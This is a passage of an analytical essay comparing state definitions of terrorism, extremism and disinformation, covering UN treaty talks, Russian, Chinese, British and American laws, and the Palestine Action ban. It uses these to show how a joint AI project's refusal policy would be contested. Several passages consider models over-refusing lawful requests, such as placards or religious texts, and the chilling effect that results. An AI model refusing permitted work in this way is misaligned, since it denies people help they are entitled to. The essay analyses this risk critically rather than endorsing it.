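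The argument that states can commit terrorism is simpler. If terrorism is wrong because it kills civilians to frighten others, it is hard to see why the same act should be called something else when soldiers commit it. Muslim-majority states have made this point most often, usually about Israel, but other states have made it too. In July 2026 Ukraine's delegate told the General Assembly that Russia's attacks on power and heating plants had become "a massive campaign of terror" against civilians. Russia's delegate replied that his country strikes only military and related industrial targets and that Kyiv attacks civilians. Under either exclusion clause, a court could not apply the convention to Russia's missile crews, because they are armed forces in an armed conflict.

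India makes the opposing case most insistently. Biplab Kumar Deb, a member of India's parliament, told the UN in October 2026 that nobody can distinguish "good" from "bad" terrorism and that nothing justifies targeting civilians. IANS's *India calls for early adoption of international pact against terrorism* (2026) reports that he cited the 2025 attack in Pahalgam, Indian-administered Kashmir, in which gunmen killed 26 civilians. India accuses Pakistan of sponsoring such attacks, which Pakistan denies. A panel appointed by Secretary-General Kofi Annan made much the same argument as Deb in 2004. It said that some people dispute the right to resist an occupation, but that occupation does not justify killing civilians.

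Any exemption for occupied peoples would also be hard to apply, because governments disagree about who is occupied. Pakistan regards the Indian-administered part of Kashmir as occupied, while India regards it as Indian territory. The Arab League's 1998 terrorism convention exempts armed struggle against foreign occupation, but not acts that threaten the territory of an Arab state. A Kurdish fighter in Iraq would therefore not be exempt, even if he considered Baghdad's rule an occupation.

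Defenders of the coordinator's text respond to concerns about state terrorism by saying that humanitarian and human rights law already binds soldiers, so a terrorism treaty can concentrate on people whom those laws reach less well. This division is reasonable in principle, but less convincing to people who have seen an army investigate itself and find no wrongdoing.

The two sides are partly arguing about different acts. The principle that no cause justifies killing civilians is a good answer to someone who defends the bus bombing, but it isn't a reason to call the ambush terrorism. The right to resist is a reason to exempt the ambush but not the bus bombing. Together, these points seem to support a compromise in which the convention exempts fighters who obey humanitarian law and covers those who break it.

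Canada's Criminal Code excludes from its definition of terrorism acts committed during an armed conflict if they comply with the international law that applies to the conflict. British law has no such exemption. In 2013 the UK Supreme Court upheld the conviction of Mohammed Gul, a student who had posted videos online, some showing insurgents attacking coalition soldiers in Iraq and Afghanistan. Gul argued that the insurgents were resisting foreign forces. The court held that attacks by a non-state armed group on a state's soldiers fall within the British definition of terrorism even in a war.

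Britain and Canada are close allies and founding members in MacAskill's plan, but they could disagree about whether the ambush was terrorism. Gul's offense was spreading videos, which is close to what an AI model does when it writes a caption or a speech for such a group. If a joint project trained its labelers on British law, a court ruling would support refusing to promote the ambush, while labelers trained on Canadian law would first have to decide whether the ambush obeyed the laws of war.

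Both sides at the UN would have to give up something important to accept the Canadian approach. India would have to agree that some attacks on its forces in Kashmir might not be terrorism if the fighting there ever counted as an armed conflict. It is unlikely to agree, since it treated the 2019 bombing that killed 40 of its paramilitary police as one of the worst terrorist attacks in its history. The OIC's members would have to accept a definition of terrorism that includes a Palestinian who bombs civilians but excludes a pilot who does the same.

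The two sides also seem far apart when they discuss actual groups. In the same 2024 debate, Saudi Arabia, speaking for the OIC, called for adding Jewish settlement movements to global terrorist lists. Israel's representative said Hamas and Hizbullah were not substantively different from the Islamic State and Al-Qaida.

### The 2007 package and the choice of words

In 2007 Maria Telalian, the Greek diplomat coordinating the talks, offered a package to bring the sides together. She kept the existing exclusions and added explicit reassurances, including that excluded acts would remain punishable under other laws and that the convention would leave humanitarian law intact. The package brought members back to negotiating a single text, but they didn't reach an agreement.

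By 2013 delegations were openly discussing whether to stop negotiating. AALCO's summary of that year's session lists three options: recommend the 2007 text, assemble a consolidated text and note the lack of consensus on it, or acknowledge that there was no reasonable prospect of consensus. Some delegations still wanted the convention to cover state terrorism, including acts by armed forces. Others wanted no change to the 2007 package. One possible compromise was to record the lack of progress and pass the matter to a working group.

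The working group met five times in the autumn of 2015, under the Sri Lankan ambassador Rohan Perera. His account, the United Nations' *Measures to eliminate international terrorism* (2015), describes a table he drew up to help delegates compare the various texts of the exclusion clause. Some delegates objected that the table overemphasized the differences between two proposals and might suggest that others had been dropped. Perera assured them that every proposal remained open and that nothing would be settled until they had agreed on everything.

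Some delegates wanted a common understanding of the terms in the exclusion clause before they accepted it. Others thought this unrealistic and said that legislators shouldn't interpret a treaty's terms in detail, because judges would do so when cases came up. Governments finish many treaties the second way. They sign the same phrase with different meanings in mind and leave the consequences to courts. Developers could agree on a refusal policy in the same way, but labelers and grading models would take the place of courts, and they would have to apply the phrase to thousands of requests before the model was released.

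The delegations still unhappy with the 2007 text said it didn't fully address foreign occupation and self-determination. They added that small differences in wording could reflect serious differences of view. Several delegations described the remaining problems as political rather than legal, and Perera agreed. He proposed continuing in a different format, but the delegates couldn't agree on that either, and the group finished without making a recommendation.

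Legal experts can write definitions of terrorism without much difficulty. Ben Saul, the UN's special rapporteur on human rights and counter-terrorism, published a report in January 2026 that aims to update a model definition, according to GICJ, a human rights organization in Geneva. Any government could copy such a definition, but governments that prefer a different one would still disagree with it.

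### Is the dispute about the definition or its scope?

Article 2 of the draft treaty, which defines terrorism, has changed little since 2002, and most of the bargaining has been over the exclusion clause. This gives some support to the view that members nearly agree on what terrorism is and disagree only about where the treaty should apply. On that view, a joint project might take Article 2 as its definition and leave the dispute over exclusions to the diplomats.

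Article 2 isn't fully settled. AALCO lists proposals by Cuba and Nicaragua to change it, and in 2015 some delegations still named the legal definition of terrorism as an outstanding issue.

The larger problem is that an exception still applies when it is moved to another article. Defining terrorism as "violence of kind X, except by parties to an armed conflict" covers the same acts as defining it as "violence of kind X" and excluding those parties in a separate article. Governments may have agreed to Article 2 only because they expected the later article to exclude the cases they objected to. A project that adopted Article 2 alone would classify the ambush as terrorism, along with much ordinary warfare, a result neither side proposed.

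The distinction still has some value for lawyers, because an act outside a treaty's scope falls under another body of law, which may punish it just as severely. Diplomats can therefore say that they have assigned the bus bombing to humanitarian law, not excused it. An AI model's policy could similarly cover the bombing under another heading. A request for help making the bomb would fall under a ban on weapons or violence, and the model should refuse it whichever exclusion clause the members preferred.

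Requests are hard to judge when "terrorism" is the only prohibited category that could apply. For example, a user might ask for a recruiting speech for the fighters that mentions the ambush with pride but contains no instructions. If the definition excludes the ambush, there may be no rule against the speech, so the choice of definition can determine whether the model writes it.

### The sessions of 2025 and 2026

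The General Assembly's Sixth Committee, where all UN members discuss legal questions, still debates the draft convention every autumn. In October 2025 delegations again called for a distinction between terrorism and legitimate struggles against foreign occupation, and several again stressed the importance of an agreed definition. The working group met twice that autumn. On November 21 the committee adopted, without a vote, a resolution that encouraged members to redouble their efforts and recommended setting up another working group in 2026 to finalize the convention.

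The United Nations' *Measures to eliminate international terrorism* page for 2026 shows that the committee returned to the subject in six meetings between October 5 and 7. The new mandate repeated the old one. A week later, India asked for a separate, planned treaty on crimes against humanity to cover terrorist atrocities that are serious enough, according to IANS's *Terrorism should be considered crimes against humanity* (2026). A conference is due to adopt that treaty in 2028. India added that the treaty shouldn't simply copy existing legal regimes.

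European governments have shown that a smaller group can agree. The European Union adopted a common definition of terrorist offenses in a 2017 directive, and its representative told the Sixth Committee in 2023 that the definition had harmonized criminal law across the bloc and could inspire the UN's working group. The directive's exclusion for armed forces uses nearly the same words as the coordinator's text. By 2024, negotiators in the Council of Europe, a larger body that includes Turkey, had provisionally agreed on a definition at the technical level.

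These successes are evidence that allies could write a joint refusal policy, but they come from states that mostly preferred the coordinator's approach to begin with. Germany and the Netherlands could bring the EU's definition into a joint project without much trouble. If India or Saudi Arabia joined, they would probably reopen the argument, from opposite sides.

Agreement may also be easier in a project with a product to release than the UN's record suggests. A government that refuses to compromise on the comprehensive convention loses very little, because UN members already have national laws, the treaties on bombings and financing, and a yearly resolution that commits them to keep trying. In a joint project, however, a member that holds out could delay a model its own businesses are waiting for. That pressure might produce an agreed text, but it wouldn't change what the members thought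 about the ambush.

### The vote of July 2026

Besides the draft convention, the UN has a Global Counter-Terrorism Strategy, a non-binding plan that the General Assembly adopted by consensus in 2006 and reviews roughly every two years. The plan does not require a definition of terrorism, so members with opposite views of the ambush could all support it. They adopted the earlier reviews without a vote, including the one in 2023. VOA's *U.S. Welcomes Review and Adoption of UN Global Counterterrorism Strategy* reports that the American government welcomed the 2023 review at the time.

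Even so, some members did not support all of the text they adopted by consensus. The 2018 review of the UN Global Counter-Terrorism Strategy reaffirmed members' determination to "end foreign occupation". The United States and Israel let the resolution pass but disassociated themselves from the paragraph containing that phrase, according to Human Rights Voices' *The United Nations Global Counter-Terrorism Strategy Review* (2018).

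The consensus ended on July 1, 2026, when the United States asked for a recorded vote. The Assembly adopted the ninth review by 140 votes to 3, with the United States, Israel and Argentina voting against. Japan abstained, but later said it had made a technical error and meant to vote in favor. These figures come from the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts Text Affirming UN Global Counter-Terrorism Strategy*. Another 49 countries were absent, according to Prokerala's *UNGA again urges adoption of terrorism convention proposed by India*.

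None of the three countries that voted against the resolution, the United States, Israel and Argentina, gave the definition of terrorism as its reason. According to a UN transcript of the meeting, the American delegate called the text of more than 170 paragraphs "bloated" and objected to its references to gender, diversity programs and the UN's development goals. The United States had proposed versions of 14 and 55 paragraphs. Israel's delegate complained that the resolution was almost identical to the one adopted in June 2023, a few months before Hamas's attack of October 7. Argentina's delegate said the strategy needed a proper review and less duplication. The vote is therefore poor evidence that the long-standing dispute over occupation has grown worse, but it does show that governments can disagree about a counter-terrorism text for reasons other than the definition.

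Several countries that voted in favor were unhappy too. Egypt and Iran regretted that the text left out proposals by Islamic countries, including some on violence against Muslims. Saudi Arabia, speaking for the OIC, said the group's members had spent "endless hours" explaining why the strategy should condemn racist and right-wing extremists who incite violence against Muslims.

The resolution also called on all states to make every effort to conclude the comprehensive convention. India has long accused Pakistan of blocking that convention, but APP's *UN General Assembly adopts resolution on ninth review of Counterterrorism Strategy* reports that Pakistan voted for the resolution. Pakistan can support a convention in general while opposing the version India wants. In a joint AI project, a unanimous vote to "refuse support for terrorism" could hide the same kind of disagreement.

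The United States lost the July vote by a wide margin and could not block the text. Under MacAskill's plan, it would hold a majority of the votes and could defeat any proposal alone.

Because they disagreed, the UN delegates largely readopted the 2023 text. South Africa's delegate called this a "technical rollover" and said it was a lost opportunity but kept a workable framework in place. A joint AI project that couldn't agree on changes to its refusal policy could also readopt its previous one. But when it wrote its first policy, it would have no earlier text to reuse, and the most convenient substitute would be the policy its contractor already used, which leaves "terrorism" undefined.

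## What do different states mean by extremism?

Governments have no common ground on what extremism means, whereas even those that argue about terrorism agree that it involves violence or serious damage. Some official definitions of extremism cover a way of dressing or a movement with no members, while others apply only to people who endanger lives. The UN Secretary-General's 2015 plan against violent extremism left each member state to define the term.

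States' definitions of extremism differ on whether violence is required, whether promoting an idea is enough, what the definition is meant to protect, and who decides whether a particular case fits it.

| Text | Must there be violence? | Is promoting an idea enough? | What it protects | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russia, law of 2002 as amended | No | Yes, for example religious superiority | The constitutional system, territory, peace between social groups | Courts, usually at the state's request |
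| Shanghai Cooperation Organization, convention of 2017 | No, "other unconstitutional actions" will do | Yes | Each member's constitutional order and territory | Each member, under its own law |
| Xinjiang, China, regulation of 2017, revised in 2018 | No | Yes, and so are some habits | Secular public life and state policy | Regional officials |
| United Kingdom, government definition of 2024 | No, hatred or intolerance will do | Yes, though merely holding a belief is not | Parliamentary democracy and other people's rights | Ministers and civil servants |
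| United States, domestic terrorism | Yes, acts dangerous to human life | No | Civilians and the government | Courts for crimes, the president for labels |

### Russia and the movement without members

The Russian Federation's *On Counteracting Extremist Activity* (2002) defines extremism with a list that includes terrorism and the creation of illegal armed forces, but also inciting social or religious animosity and claiming that people are superior or inferior because of their religion. Someone can do either of the last two without threatening anybody. Another English translation, *On Countering Extremist Activities* (2002), opens the list with "forcible alteration" of the constitutional system and violation of territorial integrity. "Forcible" describes the alteration of the constitutional system and doesn't clearly apply to the violation of territorial integrity.

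Russia passed its extremism law during the second war in Chechnya and less than a year after the September 11 attacks. According to OVD-Info (2026), a Russian human rights group, Russian experts complained even then that the law's definition was far too broad.

Russia's extremism law doesn't mention sexuality, but on November 30, 2023, the country's Supreme Court declared the "international LGBT public movement" extremist and banned it. The Justice Ministry, which brought the case, had accused the movement of inciting social and religious discord. The judge held the hearing behind closed doors, and no defendant took part, because no organization of that name existed. The movement has no membership list, so people can't easily tell whether the ban covers them, and a prosecutor can apply it to a bar owner, a charity or someone with a flag. In January 2024 a court in Nizhny Novgorod jailed a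 woman for five days for wearing rainbow earrings.

Russia has since widened the law further. SOVA Center's *Anti-Extremism Lawmaking in 2025* (2026), a review by a Moscow research group, explains that a criminal verdict against members of an "extremist community" now puts the whole group on the official list of extremist organizations, without a separate case. A lawyer quoted in The Moscow Times' *Russia Moves to Streamline Process for Labeling Groups as Extremist* (2025) objected that the state could label an entire association after convicting one member. The list includes Facebook and Instagram, whose owner, Meta, develops AI models.

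Another law of July 2025 sets fines of 3,000 to 5,000 rubles for knowingly searching for extremist material. The Justice Ministry's list of such material had more than 5,400 entries that month, according to the European Union's asylum agency (EUAA). The fines also apply to unlisted works that meet the legal definition. SOVA Center calls the penalty unprecedented even by Soviet standards, though it knew of only one person charged by the end of 2025. Someone in Russia who asks a chatbot to find a banned text may therefore commit an offense even if the chatbot refuses.

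### A shared definition that each member can widen

The Shanghai Cooperation Organization is a security bloc that China, Russia and four Central Asian states founded in 2001. Its first convention defined extremism as violent attempts to seize power, change the constitutional order or attack public security. Its newer convention (Shanghai Cooperation Organization, 2017) defines extremism as "ideology and practices" aimed at resolving political, social, racial, national or religious conflicts "through violent and other unconstitutional actions", so nonviolent actions can also qualify. The convention took effect for Russia in October 2019, according to the Russian Foreign Ministry's *Press release on the entry into force of the SCO Convention* (2019).

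These governments managed to agree partly because the convention sets a minimum definition and lets each of them keep a wider one in its own law. Any association that a member has banned as extremist under that law also counts as an extremist organization under the convention. When one member asks another to extradite somebody, the act must be a crime in both countries, but they needn't both call it extremism. A single AI model couldn't easily copy this arrangement, because it would have to either refuse whatever any member bans or give different answers in different countries.

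The human rights office of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE ODIHR, 2020) called even the bloc's earlier convention, from 2001, "very broadly cast" because it put terrorism, extremism and separatism, which are quite different things, under one set of rules.

Xinjiang, the Chinese region where most of the country's Uyghurs live, has much more detailed rules. In March 2017, its legislature adopted a regulation on "de-extremification" that lists fifteen "primary expressions" of extremism. They include wearing a face-covering veil, growing an "abnormal" beard, refusing to watch state television, marrying by religious rites without the legal formalities, and keeping children out of state education. Some of these are ordinary practices in Muslim communities. The legislature revised the regulation in October 2018. It kept the list and added a legal basis for the training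 centers where the authorities were already holding large numbers of people. Human Rights in China (2018), an advocacy group, attached the regulation to its submission to the UN committee on racial discrimination.

### The British and American approaches

The UK government's *New definition of extremism (2024)* covers promoting an ideology "based on violence, hatred or intolerance" that aims to destroy other people's fundamental rights, to undermine or replace the country's parliamentary democracy, or to deliberately make it easier for others to do either. Under the guidance, intolerance means active repression, so strong dislike isn't enough. Officials should usually look for a pattern of roughly three or more instances within six months.

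The definition applies in England and creates no crime. Departments use it to decide which groups ministers should meet and fund. A Conservative government introduced it. Steve Reed (2026), communities secretary in the Labour government that followed, told Parliament in March he would embed it across government. Beyond the Vote (2026), a website that summarizes parliamentary papers, reports that the government promised its first annual report on the state of extremism by the end of 2026.

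American federal law has no general definition of extremism. The closest legal term is domestic terrorism, which Congress defined in 2001 as crimes that endanger human life and appear intended to intimidate civilians or influence the government. The State Department keeps a list of foreign terrorist organizations, but Congress has never created a similar list for domestic groups.

President Trump signed an order on September 22, 2025 naming antifa a "domestic terrorist organization". Antifa, short for anti-fascist, is a loose label for militant left-wing activists with no common leadership. The law firm Morrison Foerster's briefing *Presidential Memorandum Signals Expanded Use of Counterterrorism Tools* (2025) describes the order as "purporting" to designate antifa, which implies doubt that the president has the power to do so.

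Three days later, the White House issued a broader memorandum, *Countering Domestic Terrorism and Organized Political Violence* (2025). It directs agencies to investigate and disrupt people engaged in political violence. It also lists ideas supposedly common to this violence, including anti-capitalism, anti-Christianity and "extremism on migration, race, and gender". According to the Council on Foundations' *Presidential Memorandum*, the attorney general may recommend further groups for the domestic terrorist label and sent guidance to federal prosecutors in December 2025.

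The policy now extends abroad. In November 2025 the State Department said it would add four European groups to its foreign terrorist list, and in July 2026 it held an international meeting on the "resurgence of political terrorism". *UK Sent Top Security Chief to Trump's Left-Wing Crackdown Summit* (Gallagher, 2026) reports that Britain sent one of its most senior security officials.

Under the statute, a court trying someone for a violent crime must look at what the person did, but an investigator following the memorandum may start from the person's views on capitalism. If American officials helped prepare labels for a joint model, the labels would depend heavily on which text they used.

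### Three requests without violence

Suppose three users each ask a model to help write a text that doesn't mention violence. The first wants a leaflet inviting people to a gay rights group's weekly meeting. The second wants a religious text that urges believers to leave state schools, give up television and live apart from secular society. The third wants a leaflet calling for a region's independence by referendum.

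The 2023 ruling makes the gay rights leaflet extremist in Russia. The Xinjiang regulation doesn't cover it, although Chinese censors might object to it on other grounds. The Shanghai convention covers groups that a member has banned, so Russia could say that the leaflet promotes an extremist organization, but a member where the group is legal wouldn't have to extradite the leaflet's author. Neither the British definition nor the American statute covers the leaflet. A federal agent might notice the memorandum's reference to gender, but it concerns ideas behind violent conduct, and the leaflet involves no such conduct.

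The religious text conflicts with the Xinjiang regulation, which lists refusing television and state schooling as signs of extremism. In Russia, its classification probably depends on whether it presents believers as better than other people. Being peaceful would do little to protect it, because Russia's Supreme Court banned the Jehovah's Witnesses as extremist in 2017 even though they refuse to bear arms. In the United States, by contrast, the Supreme Court ruled in 1972 that Amish parents could take their children out of school after eighth grade so that they could live apart from the modern world.

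Britain would most likely allow the text too, since its guidance protects the lawful expression of religious belief. That could change if the text urged believers to set up courts meant to override the state's, because the guidance lists "parallel governance structures" as a possible sign of extremism.

A recently leaked Home Office report suggests how British officials apply the definition to religion. Christian Today's *Leaked Home Office report links 'Christian extremism' to traditionalist beliefs* says the report associated "Christian extremism" with, among other things, opposition to liberal views of sexuality and gender roles. It reportedly also said that Christian nationalism is not extremist unless it involves support for violence or for overthrowing democracy. A labeler with hundreds of texts to grade might forget that distinction, remember only the list of suspicious beliefs, and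 mark a religious text for refusal because it expresses one of them.

Since 2014, Russia has banned public calls to violate its territorial integrity, with no exception for peaceful methods, so the independence leaflet would be illegal there. China would also suppress it, but mainly as separatism, which Chinese rules list separately from extremism. Britain's guidance expressly exempts parties that seek constitutional change by democratic means, and Scotland held an independence referendum in 2014. Americans may campaign for Texas to leave the union, even though the Supreme Court held in 1869 that no state can leave on its own.

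Whether a leaflet calling for independence counts as extremist under the Shanghai convention depends on what the member state's constitution permits. Uzbekistan's constitution gives one region, Karakalpakstan, the right to secede by referendum, so a leaflet calling for that vote is constitutional, at least on paper. The government proposed deleting this right in 2022 but kept it after protests in which at least 21 people died. The same leaflet about a Russian region would call for unconstitutional action.

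These results depend more on what each definition protects than on whether it requires violence. The British definition doesn't require violence, which makes it closer to the Russian law than to the American statute, yet it would allow all three texts in their simplest form. It mainly protects parliamentary democracy, a procedure people can use to seek almost any result, including the breakup of the country. The Russian law protects the territory itself, so it treats anyone who wants to change the borders as an opponent, however they go about it. Negotiators who argued only about the word "violence" could miss this difference.

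The gay rights leaflet also shows that it matters who interprets a definition. A foreign diplomat who read the Russian law in 2002 would have had no reason to think it covered gay rights. A court added that meaning in 2023. If the members of a joint project agreed on the wording but let each member's courts decide how to apply it, a court in one country could change what the model refuses without any vote by the other members.

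### Should a state wait for violence?

In 2012 the Venice Commission, the Council of Europe's advisory body on constitutional law, found the Russian law's definitions so broad and imprecise that officials could apply them arbitrarily. It also noted that legislators had dropped an earlier requirement that incitement to social hatred involve violence or calls for it, and recommended that the law require violence for incitement to discord of any kind. Fionnuala Ní Aoláin, then the UN's special rapporteur on human rights and counter-terrorism, went further in 2020, arguing that extremism has no standing in binding international law and is too uncertain a term to serve as a criminal category. In November 2018 a group of UN experts urged China to repeal the Xinjiang regulation, partly because it treats ordinary religious practice as a danger.

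The states reply that a government has to deal with the causes of violence early. The Shanghai convention's preamble calls extremism a "breeding ground for terrorism". *The Fight Against Terrorism and Extremism and Human Rights Protection in Xinjiang*, a 2019 white paper from China's State Council Information Office, presents the region's measures as a way to remove the conditions in which terrorism spreads, and cites the UN's counter-terrorism strategy in support. Chinese officials also pointed out that Xinjiang had gone more than two years without a terrorist attack.

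Britain makes a milder version of the same argument. Its guidance says that most extremist material is legal but can lead to radicalization and then to terrorism. The preventive argument is therefore more than an authoritarian excuse, and it would also come up in a joint project made up of democracies.

Clark McCauley and Sophia Moskalenko, psychologists who study radicalization, estimate that about 99% of people with radical opinions never act on them, even though people who plan bombings usually adopt such opinions first. Suppose that 10,000 people want help with separatist religious texts and that ten of them will later commit violence. Refusing everyone would turn away 9,990 harmless people and might not stop the other ten, who can write their own texts. Xinjiang's quiet years are also weak evidence that the regulation worked, because the state was detaining people on a huge scale at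 the same time, and no one can separate the effect of banning beards from the effect of the camps.

As a supporter of early action could answer, refusing a single request is far less severe than a prison sentence, because the religious text's author can still write it without the model. But a model used in every member state would apply the same rule to millions of people, who would have few rival models to turn to under MacAskill's plan.

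The British definition has critics across the political spectrum. Jonathan Hall, the independent reviewer of Britain's terrorism laws, called the proposed wording "very loose", according to *Curate's Egg*, a paper from the center-right think tank Policy Exchange. Policy Exchange also asks whether officials could use the government's approach against Reform, a right-wing party. Middle East Eye's *UK government's new counter-extremism measures called 'Prevent on steroids'* reports that critics of the 2026 measures consider the definition authoritarian. Prevent is Britain's program for identifying people at risk of becoming terrorists.

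### Palestine Action and disagreement among allies

The group whose appeal for rent money divided the British and Canadian labelers was invented, but it closely resembles Palestine Action, whose activists break into factories and smash equipment, mostly at the British arm of the Israeli weapons company Elbit Systems. On June 20, 2025, three of them broke into an air force base and damaged two military planes with spray paint. Home Secretary Yvette Cooper confirmed the same day that she would ban the group under the Terrorism Act 2000, and the ban took effect on July 5. UN human rights experts had urged her not to ban it, arguing that protesters who damage property without meaning to kill or injure anyone aren't terrorists.

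The High Court quashed the ban on Palestine Action in February 2026. It considered the ban disproportionate because only a handful of the group's hundreds of actions amounted to terrorism, according to Brussels Signal's *Court of Appeal upholds Palestine Action terror ban as prosecutions resume* (2026). On June 15 five appeal judges reversed that decision. They held that the High Court had given too little weight to the home secretary's judgment on national security and to signs that the attacks were becoming more serious, according to the press summary of the Court of Appeal's *Huda Ammori v Secretary of State for the Home Department* (2026). They also found a very real risk of injury to the public and rejected the description of the group as non-violent.

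The Supreme Court then heard the case over two days in early November. Before the hearing, Euronews' *UK Supreme Court to hear appeal against ban on Palestine Action group* (2026) noted that the ban had failed to quell support for the group and had led to mass arrests. The Jewish Chronicle's *Supreme Court defers verdict on Palestine Action ban appeal* (2026) reported that the justices reserved their judgment on November 5.

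Lawyers for Huda Ammori, the co-founder who brought the case, told the court that officials had assessed only three of the group's 385 actions over five years as terrorism. The Court of Appeal also counted three terrorist incidents, all of which caused serious property damage. The dispute in court was mainly about whether those three attacks, together with the likelihood of more, justified banning the whole group. Labelers who agree on what a terrorist act is would still need to answer this question before applying a rule about "organizations associated with terrorism".

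Jewish organizations also argued on both sides. Two of them told the justices that activists had attacked Jewish charities and businesses and that lifting the ban could encourage antisemitic violence. A third, which campaigns for Palestinian rights, called the claim that Palestine Action had targeted Jews a "fundamental fallacy".

Inviting support for Palestine Action is now a crime in Britain, and the Court of Appeal heard that police had made more than 3,000 arrests since the ban. The court noted that people can still support the Palestinian cause peacefully and demonstrate against Elbit, but it accepted that the ban would have a "chilling effect" on some who feared that officials would misread their words.

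Suppose someone in London asks a model to write a placard. British law allows them to denounce Elbit, but they risk arrest if the placard says they support Palestine Action. A cautious model might refuse both requests, which would have the same chilling effect that worried the judges. The appeal judges' finding about the risk to the public might satisfy Canada's requirement that property damage also endanger people, but someone would have to argue that it does.

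The correct label can also change over time. In March 2026, a labeler grading the placard naming Palestine Action could have cited a High Court ruling that the ban was unlawful. By July, the same labeler would have had to mark the placard for refusal, and the Supreme Court may change the label again.

Germany and the United States also differ over Antifa Ost, a German group that has beaten up people it regards as neo-Nazis. The State Department put it on its terrorist list, along with three other European groups. In 2023, a Dresden court had convicted four people connected with the group of offenses that included membership in or support for a criminal association. German law has a separate, more serious offense for terrorist associations. Both governments condemn the beatings. If a user requested an appeal for donations toward the defendants' legal costs, the US listing would give an American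 labeler, but not a German one, a reason to see it as support for terrorism.

### What "that promote violence" settles

Under OpenAI's rule against extremist agendas "that promote violence", a model can write the gay rights leaflet, the religious text and the independence leaflet, regardless of how a Russian court has ruled on a movement or whether a constitution allows secession.

The nine founders in MacAskill's plan could probably accept those three answers, but some might want a broader rule as well. Germany's constitution lets its highest court ban a party that seeks to abolish the democratic order, even if the party is peaceful. South Korea's National Security Act punishes praise for North Korea in some circumstances, even if the praise doesn't include a call for violence. If China joined, its delegates would probably say that a model that writes the religious text helps create the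 conditions for terrorism.

OpenAI's phrase also leaves open whether smashing a machine is violence. The Court of Appeal judges thought it was, and wrote that Palestine Action "overtly promotes unlawful violence amounting to terrorism". But the government's lawyer told the Supreme Court that serious damage to property could be terrorism without involving violence, according to The Jewish Chronicle. OpenAI's rule on extremism covers the group's agenda if the judges' usage is right, but if the lawyer's is right, an agenda of smashing machines could be terrorist under British law and still fall outside the rule.

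The phrase also leaves unclear whether the model should judge only a person's own words or also those of a group they name. A placard may name a banned group without calling for violence, even though the group's manual calls for it. The phrase refers to an agenda, which suggests that the model should also consider the group. The model then has to judge what the group stands for, and it may have little evidence except the opinion of a government that has banned the group or of supporters who want the ban lifted.

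Looking beyond the text is even harder when the label doesn't refer to a particular organization. Suppose a user asks for a flyer for an anti-fascist march, with a time, a place and a request to bring drums. A labeler who relies on President Trump's order could treat the march as part of a terrorist organization's agenda, while one in Berlin would probably see an ordinary demonstration. Both could say they were applying the words "promote violence" correctly.

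## What do different states mean by disinformation?

Disinformation usually means false information that someone spreads in order to deceive and that harms the public. A law that uses this definition also needs an authority to decide what is false. Governments interpret falsity, intent and harm differently, and they choose different authorities. The most prominent dispute at present is between the United States and the European Union, so it would divide MacAskill's founding members even before China or anyone else joined.

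The UN has no agreed definition of disinformation. In 2021 the General Assembly called on states to counter "all forms of disinformation", but the Secretary-General's report on that resolution, *Countering disinformation for the promotion and protection of human rights* (United Nations, 2022), found "no clear definition" of the term. UNESCO and the UN's telecommunications agency have used it for false or misleading content that can cause specific harm, whatever the motives of the people who spread it. The UN's special rapporteur on freedom of expression reserves it for falsehoods spread intentionally to cause serious social harm. Someone who forwards a false cancer cure in good faith is spreading disinformation by the agencies' definition but not by the rapporteur's. The United Nations (2023) repeated in a policy brief that no universally accepted definition exists. By then, civil society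 groups had counted at least 83 states with recent laws on false news, disinformation or defamation.

| Text | What is false? | Must there be intent? | Which harms count? | Who decides? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russia, Article 207.3 | Claims about the armed forces and some other state bodies | Yes on paper ("knowingly") | Prosecutors need not show any, but serious consequences raise the sentence | Courts, which usually follow the Defense Ministry |
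| Singapore, act of 2019 | Anything false or misleading, even in part or in context | For a crime, knowledge or reason to believe; for a correction order, no | A list that includes security, health, elections and confidence in the government | Any minister, then a court |
| European Union, Digital Services Act and code | The act has no definition | Not under the code | Effects on elections, public debate, security and health | Platforms, while regulators review their methods |
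| United States, federal policy since January 2025 | No general category | Only for particular offenses such as fraud | Those of particular offenses; the government treats censorship as the larger harm | Nobody for public debate; the buying agency for its own AI |

### Russia and the official version

Eight days after invading Ukraine in 2022, Russia made it a crime to spread "knowingly false information" about the use of its armed forces. The lower house passed the bill by 401 votes to none, according to Interfax, a Russian news agency. *Criminal liability for “false reports” and “harmful calls” expanded* (Richter, 2022) translates the new Article 207.3, which describes the forces as protecting Russia, its citizens and international peace. The wording of the offense therefore contains an opinion about the war. Penalties ranged from a fine of 700,000 rubles to 15 years in prison. Legislators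 have since extended the article to false information about state authorities, the National Guard and volunteer units, according to the EUAA.

Russia's media regulator told news outlets to publish only what official sources provided and not to call the fighting in Ukraine a war or an invasion, according to *Putin Signs 'Harsh' Law Allowing Long Prison Terms For 'False News'*, a report by the American-funded broadcaster RFE/RL. Criminal courts apply much the same test. In December 2022 a Moscow court sentenced the opposition politician Ilya Yashin to eight and a half years for a YouTube broadcast about the killing of civilians in Bucha, near Kyiv. He reported the official denial in the broadcast but plainly doubted it.

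The word "knowingly" ought to protect people who believe what they repeat. In practice, prosecutors argue that defendants must have known the truth because the Defense Ministry had published its version. OVD-Info's *Knowingly false* (2022) counted at least 59 criminal cases in the law's first three months, over things such as reposts, flyers and phone conversations.

### Singapore's correction orders

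Singapore's 2019 act has separate rules for punishing people and correcting false statements. To convict someone, a court must find that the person knew, or had reason to believe, that a statement was false and likely to cause a listed harm. The list in Singapore Statutes Online's *Protection from Online Falsehoods and Manipulation* (2019) includes damage to public health and a loss of public confidence in the government. An individual can go to prison for up to five years.

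The government's main tool, the correction order, is milder. It doesn't require anyone to remove a falsehood, according to *Protection from Online Falsehoods and Manipulation Act*, a page by the POFMA Office, the agency that administers the law. Any minister can have an order issued if a false statement of fact has reached people in Singapore and the minister thinks a correction is in the public interest. The person who made the statement must then publish a notice that calls it false, gives the government's version, or does both, even if that person had no reason to doubt the statement. A statement counts as false if it is misleading in context, so a list of accurate figures might qualify.

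Someone who disagrees must first ask the minister to cancel the order and can then appeal to the High Court, but has to obey the order in the meantime. The court can set the order aside if the statement was true or wasn't a statement of fact, if the person never communicated it, or if compliance is technically impossible. It can't set the order aside on the ground that the minister misjudged the public interest. A judge may therefore eventually rule on the facts, which a Russian defendant can't expect, but the minister's view prevails until then.

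### Europe's rules for platforms

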